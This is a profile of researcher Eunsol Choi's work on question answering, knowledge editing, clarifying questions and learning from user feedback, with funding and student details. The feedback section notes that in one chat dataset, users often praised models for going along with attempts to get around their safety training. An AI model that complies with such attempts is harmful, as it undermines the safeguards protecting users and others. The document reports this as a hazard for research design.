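Even rough estimates of duration help with calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Between 2018 and 2021, the answers to nearly half of the test questions changed. A T5 system trained on the older answers had an accuracy of 36% when scored against the 2018 answers and 17% against the 2021 answers. To measure calibration, Zhang and Choi sorted the system's answers by confidence into ten equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.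 The average gap for the T5 system doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26. Adjusting for duration cut the 2021 gap by 50% to 60% in the two systems they tested.

The adjustment signals when a system should look something up or decline to answer, but it doesn't correct wrong answers. It also doesn't account for when a fact began, so it treats a president who took office a month before training ended the same as one near the end of a term.

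### Shorter documents

Looking something up has its own costs. Retrieved documents often run to hundreds of words, which makes the model slower, and irrelevant passages can mislead it. The group's work on knowledge conflicts had already shown how heavily a model can lean on what it retrieves. Xu, Shi and Choi (2023), in *RECOMP*, therefore put a smaller model between the search and the language model to shorten the documents. They built two versions:

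- The extractive compressor picks out whole sentences. It learns from examples of which sentence, when placed in the prompt, best helps the language model produce the right answer.
- The abstractive compressor writes a summary of several documents. It learns from summaries by GPT-3.5, but the team kept these for training only if they helped the language model. The compressor can also return nothing at all if the documents are no use.

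On Natural Questions, Flan-UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, got 22.0% of the answers exactly right with no documents and 39.4% with five documents totalling 660 tokens. With a 36-token summary, about 5% of that length, it got 37.0%. On TriviaQA, using summaries instead of the full documents lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Choosing better what to keep could improve accuracy much further, since the single best sentence for each question, picked with knowledge of the right answer, would have given 60.2% on Natural Questions.

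The summaries also made the model less likely to copy wrong answers. When the five documents did not contain the right answer, the model copied a wrong one from them 81% of the time, compared with 39% for the summaries. But some summaries were not fully faithful to the documents, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell which. Xu and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset by hand and found only 80% fully faithful on Natural Questions and 67% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

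### Who can judge a long answer?

By 2023, language models were writing answers of a paragraph or more, which are harder to mark right or wrong than short ones. Most researchers scored these long answers with crowdworkers or with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a human-written one. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and explained each choice in a paragraph. Each pair contained a popular human answer and either a human answer with fewer upvotes or one generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

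The experts made 260 judgments. On average they preferred the model's answer to the human one 62% of the time, but this varied from 90% in economics and law to 24% in history, where the human answers were long and detailed. Each field had only one to three experts, so the figures for individual fields are rough. The model is also now very old.

In a sample of 50 explanations, experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 in a similar sample from crowdworkers in an earlier study. Experts also cited completeness as a deciding factor 12 times, compared with 6 for crowdworkers. One expert preferred an answer about baldness because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, but noted that both answers had missed genetics. Crowdworkers cared more about whether an answer was short and specific, which people can judge without knowing the subject.

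None of the 12 automatic metrics the team tested reliably predicted which answer the experts preferred, though some tracked narrower qualities such as coherence. This was partly because the experts agreed only partly with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since no metric can match a preference that experts don't share, Xu and colleagues recommend rating qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately instead of using a single overall score.

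Others have since repeated the exercise on a larger scale. *LFQA-E* (2024) tested 17 metrics and analysed why they fail. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) had people rate 2,079 answers by language models and compared their ratings with automatic scores, including some from language models. It found that judging finer details separately helps with some metrics.

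### Students, collaborators and funders

Two doctoral students whom Choi supervised with Durrett finished in 2023. Yasumasa Onoe, who led the studies of new entities, went to Google, and Jifan Chen, who led the fact-checking studies, went to Amazon Web Services. According to the CV that Choi posted that December, her master's students included Anirudh Srinivasan, who joined the chip company Tenstorrent, and Hung-Ting Chen, who stayed at UT Austin for a PhD. She supervised Rishi Salem's master's thesis with David Harwath. Of her undergraduates, Abhilash Potluri went to the University of Illinois for a master's, and Pranav Atreya went to Berkeley for a PhD. Shankar Padmanabhan, who led the distillation study as an undergraduate, went to Cornell for his PhD.

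The CV lists seven papers with Durrett, mostly on entities and fact-checking. Four are with Harwath, a speech researcher at UT Austin, on subjects such as translating speech directly into speech in another language. Three are with Mohit Iyyer of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who had worked on QuAC and later on long-form answers. It also gives her grants and gifts:

| Funder | Period | Amount | Subject or partners |
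|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 2023 | $1.2 million | Long answers in many languages, with Iyyer |
| Open Philanthropy | 2022 | $432,000 in total | With Durrett and Raymond Mooney |
| Cisco | 2023–24 | $200,000 | Cheaper question answering |
| Sony AI | 2023 | $100,000 in total | Knowledge inside and outside language models, with Durrett |
| UT Good Systems | 2020 | $98,000 in total | With Kaya de Barbaro and others |
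| UT Machine Learning Laboratory | 2021–22 and 2022–23 | $60,000 each | The second with Harwath |
| Google | 2021 | $60,000 | Answering information-seeking questions |
| Home Depot | 2022–23 | $60,000 | Question answering over different kinds of data |

Durrett's CV lists the Open Philanthropy project as "Seeking Edits and Explanations from Users to Generate Long, Knowledge-Rich Texts", running from June 2022 to May 2025. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, had invited proposals on AI alignment, by which it meant the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their makers wanted, even when the systems are more capable than their makers. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Durrett among the recipients, under "Techniques for enhancing human feedback". In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for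 projects in AI alignment*, that heading covers ways to get good training signals from people on tasks that would otherwise be too difficult, expensive or slow for them to judge. Both 2023 studies of propagation acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy.

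## New York University, from 2024

In 2024 Choi left Austin for NYU, where she has since held a joint post in the Courant Institute's computer science department and the Center for Data Science. Six faculty members, including Choi and He He, with whom she had built QuAC, lead the research group ML² (Machine Learning for Language). Durrett, her most frequent faculty collaborator at Austin, left UT in 2025 and is now an associate professor in the same department and center at NYU.

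Choi was a program co-chair of the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a role that involves overseeing paper selection. In December 2025, NYU announced that she had received a CAREER award, which the US National Science Foundation gives to junior faculty, for her project "Building Interactive Language Systems Navigating Rich Knowledge Sources". According to NYU Courant's *Eunsol Choi Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2025), the project deals with ambiguous questions, answers that change with the context, and sources with imperfect or outdated information. She had worked on each of these problems at Austin, mostly separately.

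### Altering the update

The Austin studies of 2023 had shown that a model trained on a new fact can often repeat it but not reason from it, and that distillation closes only part of the gap with putting the fact in the prompt. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, tried to close the rest by changing the update itself. (This is Zeyu Leo Liu. The Liu of the feedback study below is Yuhan Liu.)

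They started from MEND, one of the editing methods that had done poorly in 2023, and kept its second network, called a hypernetwork, which alters the fine-tuning update. PropMEND trains the hypernetwork like this:

1. The program computes the gradient for a new fact f, such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK". The gradient shows how to change each weight to make this sentence more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning would use it as it stands.
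2. The hypernetwork takes this gradient and produces a different one.
3. The program applies the new gradient to the language model's weights W, which gives an updated model W̃.
4. The updated model gets questions that depend on the fact, such as which year the prime minister of the UK was born. The answer, 1962, is not in the sentence about Starmer, so the model has to combine the new fact with something it already knew.
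5. The program adjusts the hypernetwork so that the right answers become more likely. It then goes back to the original language model and repeats the process with another fact.

The loss that step 5 reduces is

L = −c · (1/P) · Σ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ) + D_KL( p_W(· | x) ‖ p_W̃(· | x) )

where the qᵢ are the P questions about the fact, the aᵢ are their answers, and x is an unrelated question. The first term is small when the updated model answers correctly. The second is the same divergence as in the distillation study, and here it penalises changes to what the model says about other things. The constant c, typically 0.1, balances the two.

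Once trained, the hypernetwork needs only the text of a new fact, without questions. In the original MEND, step 4 used only paraphrases of the fact. Replacing these with propagation questions matters more than anything else in the design. When Liu and colleagues switched back to paraphrases, the accuracy of a smaller version of PropMEND fell from 57% to 11%.

They first tested PropMEND on RippleEdit, an existing dataset of changed facts and their consequences, using a language model with one billion parameters. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 76% accuracy on questions whose answer was in the new sentence and 8% on the others, slightly worse than the 9% with no update. PropMEND also reached 76% on the first group, and it got 22% on the second. Putting the fact in the prompt did equally well on the second group, and the next best editing method got 13%.

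22% is still low, but many of the questions were about obscure matters, such as Starmer's siblings, that so small a model had probably never learned. The team therefore wrote a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, that joins invented people and companies to famous entities. In one story, Adam Jacobson was born in the US, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. One question asks for the currency of the country where he was born. Some test questions involve entities or relations (such as "currency of") that the hypernetwork never saw in training. These are the accuracies for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

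| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 12.0% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

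PropMEND matches the prompt when the entities and relations are both familiar. It loses about half of its accuracy when either is new and most of it when both are, while the prompt loses little. The larger version had over seven times as much training data and a hypernetwork of 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model it edits. It is nearly perfect when both are familiar, but no better than the smaller version when both are new. The hypernetwork therefore seems to learn how to propagate particular kinds of facts rather than facts in general.

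Liu and colleagues also added only one fact or story at a time and tested only short answers. In a preliminary trial, PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) suggests why fine-tuning fails here. In Shi's example, a woman becomes a citizen of Japan. To name her country's head of state, a model must first identify "her country" as Japan and then retrieve Japan's head of state. Shi found that models start using the result of the first step in their middle layers. Fine-tuning trains them to output "Japan", but their middle-layer state at "her country" is no closer to Japan than before. When Shi replaced that state with the one the original model has after reading "Japan", the accuracy of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 rose from 21–28% to about 55% without further training. Two other models reached 35–51%.

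Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce this state by itself. After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 71% of 213 two-step questions correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. The unedited model got 54% on the same questions about its original facts. Unlike PropMEND, which learns from thousands of practice questions, LEGIBLE needs none. The two methods' scores are not comparable, because Shi used larger models and different questions. But Shi's explanation fits the PropMEND result that editing only the top five layers worked worse than editing five lower layers (41% against 57%).

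### Asking before answering

A model that gets an ambiguous question usually picks one meaning and answers that. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that ordinary preference training encourages this. People compare two replies to the same message, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Because raters don't see how the conversation would continue, they tend to prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question, even when the answer addresses something the user did not mean.

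Zhang and colleagues therefore judged each clarifying question by what came after it. They used questions for which earlier annotators had recorded several valid answers. For a question with k answers, the method has five steps:

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions.
2. A second model plays k users, each of whom wants a different one of the k answers, and replies to each clarifying question on their behalf.
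3. A third model reads each exchange and gives that user an answer.
4. The program scores each clarifying question by the share of users who got what they wanted, (1/k) · Σ 1[answer i is right].
5. The first model trains on pairs of clarifying questions and learns to prefer the one with the higher score.

They tested this on 1,960 questions, with three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The answers had F1 scores between 33 and 37, compared with 28 to 31 when an ordinary reward model, trained on ratings of single replies, had scored the clarifying questions, and 21 to 25 when the system answered directly.

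Some of this gain may be an artefact. Clarifying questions also helped a lot when the original question had only one valid answer and there was nothing to clarify. For one model, F1 on these questions rose from 25 to 38. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions are useful in general. However, GPT-4 played the user in these tests and had been given the intended answer, which a real user wouldn't know. The team threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint strongly at it.

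Always asking would also annoy people, so the team trained a version that chooses between asking and answering. Its training favors a direct answer when the two options tie, which discourages needless questions. The models learned to ask much better questions but hardly improved at deciding when to ask. One model answered 44% of questions directly and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 for choosing at random with the same share of direct answers.

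### One answer or many

If people disagree about the answer, a system can also put several views into one reply. Lake, Choi and Durrett (*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, 2024) found that alignment training pushes models towards this. This training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant whose replies people like. Earlier studies had found that it makes a model's answers less diverse, which worried people who want models to serve users with different values.

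The team compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on 434 controversial questions and 50 other open-ended ones. They drew five answers to each question and measured the overlap between pairs of answers, as the number of words both contained divided by the number of words in either. On the controversial questions, the overlap rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the aligned chat model, but the answers also became about eleven times as long. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answer could change between samples, while the chat model usually presented both sides and did so consistently.

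To check whether the chat answers had lost anything useful, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer also covered. Base answers that contained something the chat answer lacked were usually poor.

They then tried to get the same behavior from the base model without training it, by showing it examples of the chat model's answers. When the prompt also included a summary of the desired answer, the base model's answers to the open-ended questions were about as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's were to each other (0.33 against 0.34). The team takes this as evidence that alignment mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. The summary weakens the argument, since it gave the base model much of the answer's content. The models were also small, and reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training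 since then.

In a 2025 study, Hung-Ting Chen and Choi tested whether search systems find documents for every perspective on questions such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. According to the abstract in the ACL Anthology, the systems did so for only 34% of the questions.

### Learning from complaints

Chatbot users often point out what is wrong with an answer without being asked for feedback. For example, someone might ask for a graph and then ask for a label on its y-axis. Companies have many such conversations, and in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied whether models can learn from them.

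They labelled 109 conversations by hand from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. More than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety training, and the users were encouraging the model to continue, so a model that learns to repeat whatever earned praise would also learn to go along with these attempts.

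The team therefore used only the complaints. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in most of the conversations, wrote new answers to the messages that had led to complaints, either from scratch or after reading the complaint. Two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, then trained on the new answers. The team tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written for the purpose, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer, more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 graded both. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

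| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random messages, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Messages that led to complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same messages, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench, where it left Vicuna below its starting point. With LMSYS conversations, WildBench scores fell in the same way, and only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench. Most of Mistral's improvement came simply from copying a stronger model.

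Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state exactly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the actual instructions less closely. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Real users

Much of this work relies on language models to play users or grade answers. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, including Choi, examined how far such substitutes can be trusted. They built a deep research tool, which searches the scientific literature and writes a report with citations. It also infers a user's interests from papers the user picks, and suggests ways to tailor the report. In tests with simulated users and a language model as judge, its reports beat every rival's on three of five measures.

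The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the tool. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common errors that the automatic tests had missed. For example, some profiles overstated what the user knew, and some suggestions would have narrowed the report too much. The team asked four language models to predict which outputs the users had disliked, and none did significantly better than always giving the more common answer. Better prompts or special training might improve the models' predictions. But only two of 31 papers on personalization at a major 2025 conference included tests with real users, and the clarifying-question study didn't include any either.

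Choi's other 2026 papers in the ACL Anthology are mostly about training data and tests. With Fangyuan Xu, who had led RECOMP, and others, she developed a system that writes difficult practice questions for search agents. Training on these questions raised the agents' scores on standard tests by up to 23% in relative terms. Two papers with Nishant Balepur use methods from education research to improve multiple-choice tests for language models. One is about detecting flaws, such as questions that appear word for word online, and the other is about better ways to score answers, such as giving credit for declining to answer. A fourth paper identifies parts of multilingual models that find information in one language and turn it into output in another. Switching off 25 of these parts in a Llama model lowered its accuracy on reasoning tests by 37 points.

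### Public statements on risk

Choi does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk from AI or on its regulation, though she co-wrote *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Allan, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report on research into search. Some of her papers discuss narrower risks. Liu and colleagues note that training on users' conversations could leak private information and amplify bias, and they ask others to use their method only for research. Lake and colleagues caution that their findings do not show that models will handle diverse viewpoints well when the stakes are high, partly because a base model may never have learned some cultures' perspectives.
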